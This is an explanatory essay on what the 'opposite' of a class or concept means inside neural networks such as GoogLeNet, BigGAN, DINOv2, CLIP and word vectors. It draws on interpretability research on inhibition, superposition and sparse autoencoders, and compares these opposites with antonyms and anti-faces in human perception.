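If the program only follows the gradient, the result is usually noise. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* describes high-frequency patterns that people can't recognize but that still activate a unit strongly. Lowering a score can produce similar noise, since it only reverses the sign of the step.

One reason is that a classifier learns to tell categories apart in photographs without having to learn what a photograph looks like. Fleuret, in *Optimizing inputs*, concludes that there is no reason to expect a picture with the best possible score to be realistic. Another reason is the number of pixels. Suppose the program changes each of the 268,203 numbers by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average rate in the gradient is also 0.01. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0001 on average, but together they lower it by about 27,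 and a person would barely notice the difference in the picture. Olah and colleagues suspect that the network's design also contributes, because layers that skip or pool pixels create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They add that nobody fully understands where the noise comes from.

The remedy is to blur the picture slightly after each step, which brings each pixel's value closer to its neighbours'. In one dimension, the blur might replace each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. A row of alternating pixels, 0, 1, 0, 1, then becomes a uniform ½. A broad edge, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, becomes 0, 0, ¼, ¾, 1, 1, which is softer but still an edge. Repeated blurring therefore removes fine noise and leaves larger shapes for the search to build on. The blur weakens over the run. The program then enlarges the picture and repeats the process to fill in detail. Each round is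 called an octave, and blbadger used two to make the opposite of a green snake.

Blurring adds the assumption that neighbouring pixels resemble each other, which did not come from the classifier, so part of an opposite may come from the blur rather than the network. *Feature Visualization I*, another page on the site, compared pictures of four features made with and without smoothing and octaves. The pictures were clearly different but showed broadly the same patterns. This is reassuring, but the comparison used a related network, InceptionV3, and pictures that raised a feature. Opposites from GoogLeNet could be more sensitive to these methods.

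How coherent the pictures are also depends on the network. *Image Generation with Classification Models I* reports that GoogLeNet gives more coherent pictures than InceptionV3, even though InceptionV3 tends to classify more accurately. A network that produces clearer opposites hasn't necessarily learned the categories better.

### A low score is not a low probability

The code that makes these opposites lowers the class score, not the probability. Two invented pictures show how much these measures can differ, even in a classifier with only three categories.

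| Picture | Cat score | Dog score | Car score | Cat probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −2 | 5 | 0 | about 0.1% |
| Second | −10 | −9 | −9 | about 16% |

The second picture has a far lower cat score but a much higher cat probability, because its other scores are low as well.

A search that lowered the probability of "cat" would tend to stop at dog-like pictures such as the first. The probability p changes with the cat score at a rate of p(1 − p), which is about 0.13 for the second picture and 0.0009 for the first. Once any other category dominates, this rate is close to zero, so the search has almost no gradient to follow.

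Using the score avoids this, but a search can then lower the cat score just by lowering every score. Training depends only on the probabilities, which stay the same if 100 is added to every score, so it doesn't fix what a score of −10 means in one picture compared with another. In *Image Generation with Classification Models I*, resizing a picture shifted the scores of all the categories without necessarily changing how the target compared with the rest.

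A safer method is to lower the cat score minus the average of all the scores. By that measure, the dog in the first picture gets −3 and the second picture, which resembles nothing, gets about −0.7, so the dog is less cat-like. blbadger doesn't subtract the average, so some of the published opposites may have low scores partly because all the scores fell.

### What GoogLeNet returned

blbadger first tried a simpler method. GoogLeNet gives a score for every category, so a picture built to score highly for "stoplight" also has scores for the other 999, and the lowest of these might point to the opposite. The results were dull. The same few categories kept coming up for many different starting points, usually with no apparent connection to them.

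The explanation given is that many categories score close to the minimum, so which one scores lowest means little. Near-ties would make the answer unstable, but on their own they should spread it across many categories. The same answers recur, which suggests that a few categories score low for almost any picture. Subtracting each category's average score over a large set of pictures would test this, and might make the method work.

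Minimising the score gave more varied results, and for many objects the picture was a mixture of things. The opposite of a piano looked like several different insects, and the opposite of a bonnet looked like a mousetrap spring on fire. The opposite of a green snake had the gills of an axolotl, a kind of salamander, and the feet and scales of a crocodile. Other opposites were easier to understand. The opposite of toilet paper was a syringe, which blbadger explains by noting that toilet paper is soft, flat and wavy while a syringe is thin and pointed.

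The opposites of snakes were usually lizards or amphibians, and those of several birds were fish. Dogs gave the clearest results. Nearly every breed had a recognisable opposite, which was another dog. The opposites of large, long-haired dogs with hidden ears were small, thin dogs with upright ears. The opposite of the border collie was the bloodhound, and that of the Ibizan hound was the Tibetan mastiff.

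blbadger finds these pairs logical, and most people can see the contrast between a sleek hound and a shaggy mastiff. Some of the descriptions are loose, however. The Ibizan hound appears as a small dog, but the real breed is about as tall as many Tibetan mastiffs, and the bloodhound's "squashed" face has a long muzzle in life. The generated pictures may have looked as described. The pairs also need the same check as Shane's BigGAN pictures, a rating by people who have not seen the starting breed.

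The names come from GoogLeNet itself. The program named each finished picture after the category with the highest score, and would have done so even if the picture showed nothing in particular. A network's labels are unreliable for pictures built from its own gradients, since these may contain patterns that affect its scores but that people wouldn't notice and that wouldn't affect other networks. A second classifier could easily label the same pictures. The experiment used only one network and was published on a personal website, without peer review or any count of how often each pattern held.

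### Why the opposite of an opposite is something else

The Ibizan hound's opposite is the Tibetan mastiff, but the mastiff's opposite is a terrier. blbadger found that two classes were rarely each other's opposites, and that most pairs came less close than the hound and mastiff did.

A network with perfectly symmetrical directions could give the same result because it has a limited number of names. For example, suppose three breeds are on a clock face, with the hound at 12, the mastiff at 5 and the terrier at 11, and the opposite of a position is the point straight across. The hound's opposite is 6 o'clock. No breed is there, so it gets the name of the nearest one, the mastiff. The mastiff's opposite is 11 o'clock, so it gets the name terrier, even though the hound is only an hour away.

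There are more reasons why GoogLeNet's second search may not return to the original. It starts again from noise and keeps only the name "Tibetan mastiff" from the first picture. It lowers the mastiff score but doesn't have to raise the hound's. Similarity in this network is also asymmetric. When blbadger defined each category's nearest neighbour as the one with the second-highest score for that category's picture, one category could be the nearest neighbour of another without the reverse being true.

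The asymmetry is therefore weak evidence that GoogLeNet represents opposites in an unfamiliar way. The hound's rank among the 1,000 scores for the mastiff's opposite would be more informative. A rank of second or third would mean that the relation was nearly symmetric and that naming only the top-scoring class hid this, whereas a rank of 600th would mean that the two searches lead in different directions.

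### Why dogs might turn into other dogs

About 120 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories are dog breeds. If opposites were labeled at random, roughly 12% would be labeled as dogs, so chance cannot explain why the opposite of nearly every breed was another breed. A natural explanation is that the network has to distinguish many similar animals, so it learns to treat the features of one breed as evidence against another.

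The usual training rule partly supports this. For each photograph, it pushes down the score of every wrong category in proportion to the probability the network currently gives that category. Suppose the network gives a photograph of a mastiff a 5% probability of being an Ibizan hound, and a photograph of a piano 0.001%. Training on the mastiff then pushes the hound's score down 5,000 times as hard as training on the piano. Over many photographs, shaggy coats and drooping ears should acquire large negative weights for the hound, while piano keys should have little effect. A search for the image with the lowest hound score would then add shaggy coats and drooping ears.

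However, dogs also share features such as fur and muzzles, which probably raise the score of every breed. If these shared features add 3 to the hound's score and the shaggy coat subtracts 5, a shaggy dog scores −2, which is lower than the 0 of an empty picture. But if the coat subtracts only 2, the shaggy dog scores 1, and the search would get a lower score by removing the dog. The explanation therefore works only if the contrasting features lower the score by more than the shared ones raise it, or if the search can add the contrasting features without the shared ones.

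Other animals fit this explanation less well. ImageNet has dozens of kinds of bird and more than a dozen kinds of snake, but blbadger reports fish as the opposites of several birds, and lizards or amphibians as the usual opposites of snakes. Evidently, a category can have many close relatives without having one of them as its opposite. Perhaps dog breeds are harder to tell apart than birds are, or perhaps a snake's score falls fastest when legs appear, and no other snake has legs. Both suggestions came after the results, so neither is convincing without a test.

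The explanation based on the crowding of dog breeds is therefore still a hypothesis. A first test would be to list the features with the most negative weights for "Ibizan hound" in GoogLeNet and check whether they favour other dogs. A stronger test would be to merge all the breeds into a single category, retrain the network, and see whether the opposite of a dog is still a dog. It would also help to know how often objects such as pianos have dogs as opposites, because a network trained on so many dogs might add dog features to pictures of other things. *Image Generation with Classification Models I* notes something similar in GoogLeNet's picture of a neck brace, where the wearer's face looks like an animal's.

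### Five kinds of cat

GoogLeNet has no single "cat" score to lower. The blog post *can a deep net see a cat* (2016) points out that ImageNet has no general category for cats, but has separate ones for tabby, tiger cat, Persian, Siamese and Egyptian cat. The complete set of opposites covers all 1,000 categories, including these five, but blbadger discusses the results for dogs, snakes and birds and doesn't discuss the opposites of cats.

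Lowering only one of the five cat scores may leave a cat in the picture, just as lowering the score of one dog breed left a dog. Lowering their sum doesn't solve the problem. If the Persian score fell to −20, the Siamese score rose to 6 and the other three stayed at 0, the total would be −14, but the picture could still be an obvious Siamese. A better rule is to lower whichever score is highest at each step, so that no cat score stays high while the search lowers another. blbadger uses a similar rule to draw two categories in one picture, raising whichever score is lower at each step.

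Separate opposites for the five kinds of cat would still help to test the explanation for dogs. The cats formed a group on blbadger's map of nearest neighbours, so GoogLeNet treats them as similar, but a Persian can be confused with only four other kinds of cat, compared with more than a hundred other kinds of dog for a border collie. If crowding keeps a dog's opposite a dog, the opposite of a Persian should be another cat much less often than the opposite of a border collie is another dog.

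## Does the network use its opposites, or are they by-products of the arithmetic?

An opposite counts as one of the network's own concepts only if ordinary inputs, such as photographs, produce that representation or something close to it, later layers use it, and it affects what the network does. Otherwise, it is only a point that the arithmetic can reach.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) proposes two similar tests for whether part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or altering the part must remove or alter the concept's role in the network's predictions. The condition about later layers is worth stating separately because networks compute many numbers that they then discard.

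Shane's negated jeans vector easily meets two of the conditions, because every later stage of BigGAN uses the category vector and reversing it changes the picture. But almost any other 128 numbers would change the picture too, and BigGAN never received a negated category vector in training. StyleGAN's anti-faces may be a stronger case, since a reflected face can still look like an ordinary one. Checking a particular anti-face would require searching for random numbers that the generator converts into the reflected vector.

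GoogLeNet's opposites have a different problem. Many photographs get a low score for "Ibizan hound", but once another category dominates, the hound's probability is already close to zero. If a photograph scores 10 for "tabby", lowering the hound's score from −5 to −15 doesn't change the network's answer. A search for the lowest possible hound score therefore keeps lowering the score even when this has almost no effect on the final probabilities.

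### What happens to a negative response

Between its layers, GoogLeNet applies a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). A neuron that computes −0.1 and a neuron that computes −50 both pass on 0, so the difference between them is lost to later layers. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) studied GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. They doubt, for this reason, that the images with the most negative responses mean anything to the network.

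Negative weights are still useful, and they make up slightly more than half the weights in every ImageNet classifier that Hamblin and colleagues checked. In their example, a banana feature must not respond to a duck's bill. The feature could subtract 6 for feathers, which would outweigh the 3 it adds for yellow and the 2 it adds for a curved shape.

| Picture | Without the negative weight | With it | After ReLU |
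|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Duck with a yellow bill | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| Feathers alone | 0 | −6 | 0 |

The negative weight keeps the duck from counting as a banana. It makes no difference to the feathers, because the feature would output 0 for them anyway. But a search for the opposite of a banana finds the feathers, because they have the lowest value.

Hamblin and colleagues use the term "maximally tense images" for pictures like the duck, which strongly excite and strongly inhibit a feature at the same time. To find these images, they multiply each number in an earlier layer by the rate at which the feature's response changes with it. The positive products add up to the excitation and the negative ones to the inhibition. This method works only if the excitation and inhibition add up to roughly the feature's actual response. For the class scores of several classifiers, the match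 was nearly perfect at most layers but poor at the pixels, and it was worse in networks that use batch normalisation, which rescales their features.

When the method was applied to a neuron that detects curves, the images that excited the neuron most showed curves facing one way, and those that inhibited it most showed curves facing the opposite way, which most people would accept as an opposite. Plain patches of colour neither excited nor inhibited it. After ReLU, though, the neuron outputs zero for both the reversed curve and the plain patch, so a later layer that receives input only from this neuron gets the same input for both.

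This argument is strongest for single neurons in classifiers like GoogLeNet, and it doesn't rule out every opposite. Another neuron may respond positively to the reversed curve, so the network can have that information without getting it from the first neuron's negative values. A direction can also run across many neurons, and moving backwards along it may lower a neuron's value from 5 to 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Many newer image networks are transformers, whose layers pass on vectors with their negative values intact.

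### Can people guess what inhibits a feature?

If a feature's two ends made up a meaningful pair, someone who had seen one end might be able to pick out the other. Hamblin and colleagues tested this with 48 people recruited online, using 15 features from each of three layers of InceptionV1, one early, one in the middle and one late. To get the features, they sorted each layer's responses to ImageNet photographs into 1,000 clusters and took the centres of 15 clusters at random. They used cluster centres instead of single neurons because earlier work had found cluster centres easy for people to interpret.

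In each trial, a participant saw six images that strongly excited a feature, alongside nine others: the image that excited the feature most, the image that inhibited it most, and seven distractors. The distractors affected the feature only moderately but produced strong activity in the layer as a whole, so that they would show clear objects rather than stray bits of background. The participant picked the exciting image, then the inhibiting one, and learned the right answers after every trial. A random guess would find the exciting image one time in nine.

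People were good at picking the exciting image in all three layers. They were significantly better at picking the inhibiting image in the early layer than in the other two (p ≈ 0.00001). Hamblin and colleagues conclude that, in the later layers, people could not easily infer a feature's opposite from its examples. The paper shows the accuracies in a chart without giving percentages.

The result for the early layers has a simple explanation. The first layer multiplies pixel values by fixed weights and adds the results, so reversing the pattern reverses the sign of the response, apart from a constant. A feature that responds most positively to orange above black therefore responds most negatively to black above orange. Participants did all 15 trials for one layer in a row, so anyone who spotted the colour reversal could have used it in the remaining trials. They had no such rule for the late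 layers, where the pairs look arbitrary to Hamblin and colleagues too.

People's failure in the later layers is harder to explain. The pairs may be arbitrary, or they may follow a rule that people don't recognise, as an alien concept would. A second classifier could help to distinguish these possibilities. If it were trained on half of the features and could predict the inhibiting images of the other half, the pairs would follow a rule that people had missed. The test with people also relied on one inhibiting image per feature, and a single extreme image can be unrepresentative.

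### Two unrelated things on one line

Work on superposition gives a reason to expect arbitrary pairs. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied this in very small networks that had to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list.

In the smallest case, the network stores two features in one number. If a is the amount of whiskers in a picture and b is the amount of piano keys, the network can store h = a − b and later recover whiskers as ReLU(h) and piano keys as ReLU(−h).

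| Picture | a | b | h | Recovered whiskers | Recovered keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Piano | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Cat on a piano | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The method works perfectly unless both features appear together. If each appears independently in one picture in 100, about two pictures in 100 contain exactly one of them and only one in 10,000 contains both. The network can therefore represent a second feature while making only rare mistakes, such as on a picture of a cat on a piano.

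Putting two such features in opposite directions causes the least error because of ReLU. When only whiskers are present, the calculation for piano keys gives −0.8, which ReLU turns into the correct answer, 0. If the two features pointed in similar directions, whiskers would produce a false positive reading for piano keys. Elhage and colleagues note that ReLU makes negative interference harmless when only one feature is active.

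Reversing the whiskers vector changes 0.8 to −0.8, which the network treats as piano keys. This opposite meets all three conditions, since photographs of pianos produce it, later layers respond to it, and it affects what the network recognises. But the network is using the concept of piano keys, which people also have. Keys and whiskers are opposites here because the network saves space by representing them with opposite signs of the same number. An opposite can therefore be a real concept without being opposite in meaning, the way cold is to hot.

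With more features, the arrangements get more complicated. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with 400 features and 30 dimensions. Over a wide range of settings, it used about half a dimension per feature, which they traced to features stored in opposite pairs. Other settings gave triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. In a triangle, three features share two dimensions and point 120° apart, so the reverse of one feature lies halfway between the other two and would register as both at half strength. In a pentagon, the reverse of one feature would register as two others at about 0.8 each. This kind of packing would produce opposites that look like mixtures of unrelated things, as many of GoogLeNet's did, although minimising a class score can produce mixtures for other reasons.

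### Which features end up opposite each other

Which features a model places opposite each other depends partly on how often they occur together. When Elhage and colleagues made some features unlikely to occur together, the models tended to place them opposite each other. They placed features that usually occurred together at right angles or, if there was no room, close to each other. In one experiment, six features formed two groups of three, and the members of a group always appeared together. With three dimensions available, the model often placed each feature opposite a member of the other group.

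Suppose one group is fur, ears and eyes and the other is corners, windows and doors. The opposite of fur would then be part of a building, but nothing in the data would favor windows over doors, so chance in training would determine which part. This would explain why Shane noticed broad, loose contrasts in BigGAN, such as organic things turning into geometric ones, while individual pairs remained baffling. Nobody has tested whether BigGAN's opposites arise this way.

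*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) measured how much the accidents of training affect the arrangement of classes in small models that had to fit three times as many classes as they had dimensions. For each kind of data, it measured how far ten trained models agreed on which classes lay close together and which lay far apart, with 1 meaning complete agreement. With uncorrelated inputs, the agreement was only 0.17 to 0.18. Correlations in pairs raised it to between 0.25 and 0.47, and "global" correlations to between 0.80 and 0.92. Shane's warning that a retrained BigGAN might have quite different opposites would therefore hold for data with little structure and might fail for data with a lot.

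Photographs and text both have a lot of structure. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists of the words that occur together in passages from the internet. Related words ended up near each other, where their overlap helped the network recover them, and some groups formed rings. If a network arranged the months in a ring, the reverse of January would be July, an opposite people would recognise. So the need to save space can produce sensible pairs as well as absurd ones, depending on the data.

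### From small models to real ones

Most of this evidence comes from models with a few dozen dimensions, trained on artificial data. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear what carries over to real networks, and they suspect the neat geometry is partly peculiar to their models.

Hamblin and colleagues looked for signs of superposition in InceptionV1. They took 20 random neurons in a layer and, for each one, collected the images that produced the most excitation and inhibition combined. If the neurons responded to unrelated things, these sets of images should differ. In the deeper layers they overlapped heavily, and some images were in the top 100 for at least 15 of the 20 neurons. The images that activated each neuron most strongly hardly overlapped. The shared images usually showed one obvious thing, such as a dog's face, a bird or an emergency vehicle, so Hamblin and colleagues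 think the network stores these things in superposition, where they interfere with many unrelated neurons. This evidence is indirect, and it does not show that any two features are stored as opposites.

An experiment with small networks complicates the reading of GoogLeNet's opposites as pictures of the evidence against a category. Hamblin and colleagues trained these networks to compute the absolute values of six numbers. With 12 neurons in the middle layer, each input affected only its own output, but with fewer neurons, inputs both excited and inhibited unrelated outputs, and the two effects cancelled. Similarly, a negative weight between fins and cats may be there to cancel excitation that fins cause elsewhere in the network, rather than because the network has learned that cats have no fins. The search for a low cat score would add fins in either case.

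### Directions with two meaningful ends

Some directions seem to have a meaning at both ends. The best evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to describe another network's representations. A sparse autoencoder has a long list of directions, called its dictionary, and describes each representation as a sum of a few of them. Most versions allow only positive amounts, so if a network represented old and young as opposite ends of one line, the autoencoder would need two entries pointing in opposite directions.

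Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, found entries of this kind in DINOv2, a transformer trained on unlabelled images. Their dictionary had 32,000 directions for representations of 768 numbers, and used at most eight directions to describe each small patch of an image. Some entries came in almost exactly opposite pairs, which Fel and colleagues interpret as the two poles of one meaningful axis. The method required every entry to be a mixture of representations that real images had produced, so neither pole is merely the other with its sign reversed, and both meet the condition that ordinary inputs reach them. This doesn't show that the two poles are related in meaning, because whiskers and piano keys would also give an opposite pair.

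The same study has a clearer example of a negation that a network has learned. Some of DINOv2's features, which Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere" concepts, are active everywhere in an image except on a certain object. When the researchers added a simple classifier on top of DINOv2 and calculated how much each feature contributed to its decisions, these features were among those it relied on. Real images produce these features and the classifier uses them, but the classifier was added for the study and isn't a later layer of DINOv2. An "Elsewhere" feature for rabbits also covers everything around the rabbit, including grass, sky and fences, so it works more like the word "not" than like the word "cold", and people can also say "not a rabbit".

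Another way to look for two-ended features is to let the autoencoder use negative amounts. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) does this by changing how the autoencoder chooses which dictionary entries to keep. Suppose the amounts for four entries are 3, −4, 1 and −0.5, and the autoencoder may keep two. The usual method keeps the two largest, 3 and 1, while AbsTopK keeps the two furthest from zero, 3 and −4, with their signs.

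Zhu and colleagues tested this on four language models but no image models. In their worked example, they wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "man" or "woman", and found one feature that was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". AbsTopK also reproduced the models' representations more accurately than two standard methods at most settings. In one test, a classifier had learned to confuse gender with profession because its training examples included only male professors and female nurses. Removing selected features should undo the confusion. On a scale where 1 is complete success, AbsTopK scored 0.35 in one layer of the model Qwen3-4B, while the two standard methods scored 0.26 and 0.28. AbsTopK scored highest on this test in all eight layers they tried, but not in every comparison on other tests.

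A better fit doesn't show that the two ends are related, since one signed entry could hold whiskers and piano keys as compactly as "man" and "woman". *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that allowing negative amounts effectively doubles what a dictionary of a given size can hold, which may explain part of the gain. Even so, in that study's tests on the language model Pythia-160M and on DINOv2, AbsTopK reproduced the representations less accurately than the standard method. The paper suggests that differences in training may explain the conflict with the earlier result. For image networks, the one direct comparison is evidence against two-ended features, although a method can be less accurate overall and still find some real ones.

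Fel and colleagues also propose a view of representations in which reversing a direction makes little sense. They suggest that DINOv2 places each image patch among a few typical examples of several kinds, for instance close to "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures. A concept would then be a bounded region around an example rather than an endless line. Moving away from "rabbit" leads first to other animals within the region and then out of the region. They present this as a hypothesis and report some signs that support it.

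### Why a negated CLIP vector matches no picture

Geometry alone sometimes determines whether real inputs can reach an opposite. CLIP, the model that ConceptLab used to compare pictures with words, gives each picture a vector. People usually compare two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. CLIP's picture vectors lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated pictures tend to have a positive cosine.

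Suppose every vector has length 1 and the average cosine between two pictures is 0.5. The average vector then has a squared length of 0.5, and a typical picture points about 45° away from it. Negating the vector of a typical cat picture turns it to about 135° from the average. If the cat picture had a positive cosine with every picture in a collection, its negation has a negative cosine with all of them. No photograph produces that negated vector, so CLIP cannot be using it to sort photographs into groups.

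Someone could still ask for the picture nearest to the negated cat, and a search would return one. Reversing a vector only reverses the sign of its cosines, so the result is simply the picture least similar to the cat. It may have little to do with cats. Write the average vector as m, the cat as m + c and another picture as m + d. Their similarity is

m·m + m·c + m·d + c·d

The term m·d does not involve the cat. A picture unusually far from the centre of the cone has a low m·d whatever it is compared with, so it can come up as the opposite of a cat, a piano and a birdhouse. A similar cause may explain why the same lowest-scoring categories kept recurring in GoogLeNet for unrelated starting points.

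Reflection through the average avoids the worst of this problem. It turns m + c into m − c, which in this example is also typically about 45° from the average and about as long as a real picture's vector. The opposite is therefore at a plausible distance from the centre, but real pictures don't necessarily lie in every direction at that distance, so it may still not correspond to any picture.

### Do networks have concepts at all?

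These tests assume that a network can have concepts of its own, which philosophers dispute. Freiesleben argues that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. He counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. Engineers often reuse most of a network trained for one task in another, with little new training, which would not work if the network had learned only quirks of its first set of pictures. Some of what networks learn matches human concepts, since adding or subtracting a direction for "red" changes how strongly a classifier favours "fire engine". Adversarial examples suggest that networks also use patterns that people ignore. Freiesleben speculates that people lack far more useful concepts than they have.

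Freiesleben does not think that networks keep these concepts in single neurons or other units. One well-known project matched units with objects that people had outlined in photographs. Even the best examples overlapped with the outlines by only about 30%, and an overlap of 4% was enough to count as a match. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". Removing units that seemed to represent something typically reduced performance on a class by about 8%, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben also notes that minimising a neuron's response points to different concepts from maximising it. An opposite made from a single neuron is therefore weak evidence of a concept, even if the network as a whole has many concepts.

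*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) argues that people share concepts partly because they have to communicate, whereas classifiers don't and can often take shortcuts. It also objects to testing networks on inputs unlike anything in the training data, because networks that perform equally well on ordinary data can disagree there. Most opposites are inputs of this kind. A sceptic would therefore say that the opposite of a cat shows how a formula behaves where training did not constrain it, and that a second network would give a different opposite for no interesting reason.

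Freiesleben and König accept that such tests can be useful for finding faults. The duck and banana example suggests that the tests can sometimes also reveal features the network uses. The feathers in the banana's opposite come from a weight that keeps ducks out of the banana category, although a picture of only feathers plays no part in excluding them. Similarly, the gills and feet in GoogLeNet's opposite of a green snake might each help to rule out snakes in ambiguous photographs, while the creature that combines them is a by-product of the search.

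A view between these positions, which Freiesleben attributes to the philosopher Boge, is that networks develop "functional concept proxies". These serve some of a concept's functions in certain settings but lack its meaning and its links to other concepts. An opposite could be such a proxy if the network relied on it for some task.

The standard test for a concept starts with labelled examples, but nobody can label photographs as showing the opposite of a cat. An experimenter could instead take a direction along which images become more cat-like and set all values below its midpoint to the midpoint, leaving the cat end unchanged. If the network then worked as well as before, the opposite end was a by-product. If it became worse at recognising pianos, the opposite end represented a familiar concept that happened to lie along the same direction. A drop in performance on photographs with no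 obvious connection to one another would be more interesting, especially if a separately trained network grouped the same photographs together.

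## Do people have opposites of this kind?

People have rules for forming opposites in language, and they can extend these rules to words with no agreed opposite, such as "cat". Their vision also responds to some opposites they cannot name.

### How opposites work in language

Linguists distinguish several kinds of opposite. Hot and cold are gradable, because they lie on a scale, and water can be neither. Dead and alive are complementary, because an animal that isn't one must be the other. Tying and untying are reversive, because each undoes the other. Every kind needs something to reverse, and the word "cat" doesn't specify what that is.

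*Good and bad opposites* (Paradis, Willners and Jones, 2009) describes antonyms (words with opposite meanings) as both minimally and maximally different. "Hot" and "cold" both describe temperature and differ only in being at opposite ends of the scale. Most pairs that speakers consider good opposites are adjectives. Even a small child can instantly give the opposite of "good", but an adult hesitates when asked for the opposite of "grim" or "calm".

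In a 1986 experiment by Herrmann and others, summarised by Paradis and colleagues, people rated 100 word pairs from 1 (not antonyms) to 5 (perfect antonyms). "Maximize" and "minimize" scored 5.00, and "daring" and "sick" scored 1.14. Pairs scored higher when they differed on one clear dimension and when the words lay equally far from its midpoint on opposite sides. A good antonym is therefore much like a network's reflection through the mean, except that it reverses one dimension instead of all of them.

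Context often determines which dimension people reverse. The opposite of "dry" is "wet" for a towel and "sweet" for a wine. When Murphy and Andrew asked people in 1993 for the antonyms of 14 adjectives, the answers depended on whether the adjective came with a noun. When a system requires an opposite for every word, some have to be invented. Paradis and colleagues mention Princeton WordNet, a database that arranges English adjectives around pairs of direct opposites and pairs "angry" with "unangry".

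### From "man" to "cat"

In a word-association test, a person hears a word and says the first word that comes to mind. Clark (1970), in *Word Associations and Linguistic Theory*, explains many of the most common answers with a minimal-contrast rule: reverse one feature of the word's meaning and keep the rest. "Man" has the features human, adult and male, so reversing "male" gives "woman" and reversing "adult" gives "boy". Clark puts the features in order and proposes that people usually reverse the last one. Some of his percentages follow.

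| Word given | Last feature reversed | Feature before it reversed | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | woman, 62% | boy, 8% | girl, 3% |
| woman | man, 53% | girl, 9% | boy, 1% |
| father | mother, 65% | son, 15% | daughter, 2% |
| son | daughter, 42% | father, 28% | mother, 3% |
| here | there, 67% | now, 6% | then, 0% |

Nobody asked these people for opposites, so the figures measure how readily one word brings another to mind, not how good an opposite it is. But when a word has an antonym, the antonym is the dominant response. Clark cites a 1964 study by Deese of 80 adjectives with familiar opposites, in which the most common response to each adjective was its opposite.

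The links can also be stronger in one direction. "Shallow" brings up "deep" more often than "deep" brings up "shallow", perhaps because "deep" has another sense, as in "three feet deep". GoogLeNet's opposites rarely worked in both directions, but asymmetry alone doesn't make an opposite foreign to people.

For many words, reversing one feature gives a meaning that no English word expresses. Clark argues that people then have to apply the rules again, which may take them far from the original word, though they should keep its most basic features. His table doesn't include "cat", but his rule could explain why people might answer "dog". If a cat is an animal, a pet and a feline, reversing only the last feature leaves a pet that isn't feline, and "dog" is the most familiar word that fits.

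Someone else might reverse "tame" and say "tiger", or think of who chases whom and say "mouse". People can therefore find opposites for a cat, but they have no agreed feature to reverse.

This makes it less strange that GoogLeNet turns dogs into other dogs, because it also keeps the category and changes the details. But it changed size, coat and ears together, which is more than a minimal contrast. When BigGAN turned guacamole into a tower, it kept nothing as obvious as the category.

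### Why negating a word's vector does not give its antonym

Programs that process language also represent words as vectors, which they learn based on which words appear near each other in large collections of text. "Hot" and "cold" appear in similar sentences, so they get similar vectors. *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* (2019) notes that in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, the words nearest to "small" include "large" and "big" as well as "tiny" and "little". According to *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), "cat" and "dog" can also appear as similar as true synonyms, and later studies report the same problem in transformers.

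We would expect this from the minimal-contrast rule. Suppose a word's vector had 50 equally important features, each +1 or −1, and its antonym reversed one of them. The cosine between the two words would be (49 − 1)/50, or 0.96. Negating the word's vector reverses all 50 features, giving a cosine of −1 with the original, so the result is far from the antonym.

Real word vectors don't have such tidy features, but the same thing happens. *Revisiting Additive Compositionality* (Naito, Yokoi and colleagues, 2021) reports a cosine of about 0.5 between "love" and "hate" in skip-gram word vectors. Negating "love" changes this to −0.5, so "hate" is much closer to "love" than to negated "love". Mimno and Thompson, in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, found that skip-gram vectors all point in roughly the same direction, though the GloVe vectors they trained for comparison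 did not. A negated skip-gram vector should therefore point away from nearly the whole vocabulary, just as a negated CLIP vector points away from pictures.

Naito and colleagues propose choosing a category before reversing anything. In their example, the opposite of "mother" is "father" among parents but "daughter" in the relationship between parent and child. They subtract the average vector of the words in the category, weighting each word by its frequency, which leaves the word's displacement d from that average. If the word makes up a share p of the category's uses, the displacement for "in this category but not this word" is approximately

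−[p/(1 − p)] × d

This is because the weighted displacements of all the words in a category must add up to zero, so the other words together have to balance d.

If the category contains only "mother" and "father", and they are equally common, p is ½ and the formula takes "mother" exactly to "father". But it would also take "cat" exactly to "piano" if the category contained only those two words instead, so the opposition comes from the choice of category. With ten equally common pets, the result for "cat" is −d/9, which is close to the centre and is the average of the other nine pets rather than the dog in particular.

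The paper's only test of this formula is a plot of the numbers from −9 to 9, excluding zero. With only the positive numbers, 1 and 9 fell on opposite sides of the average. When the negative numbers were included, 1 and 9 fell on the same side and the negative numbers fell on the other. This fits the formula but doesn't show that it finds antonyms in general.

Word vectors contain information about opposites, but reversing the sign of the whole vector is a poor way to extract it. *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings* (2020) shows that a trained transformation can use these vectors to separate antonyms from synonyms.

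### Anti-faces in human vision

Many psychologists think of faces as points in a "face space", each displaced from an average face at the centre. *Visual adaptation and face perception* explains that the direction of the displacement gives a face its individual character, and the length gives the strength of that character. Lengthening the displacement produces a caricature, and shortening it produces a blander version of the same person. Continuing through the average to the other side produces an anti-face, as in StyleGAN.

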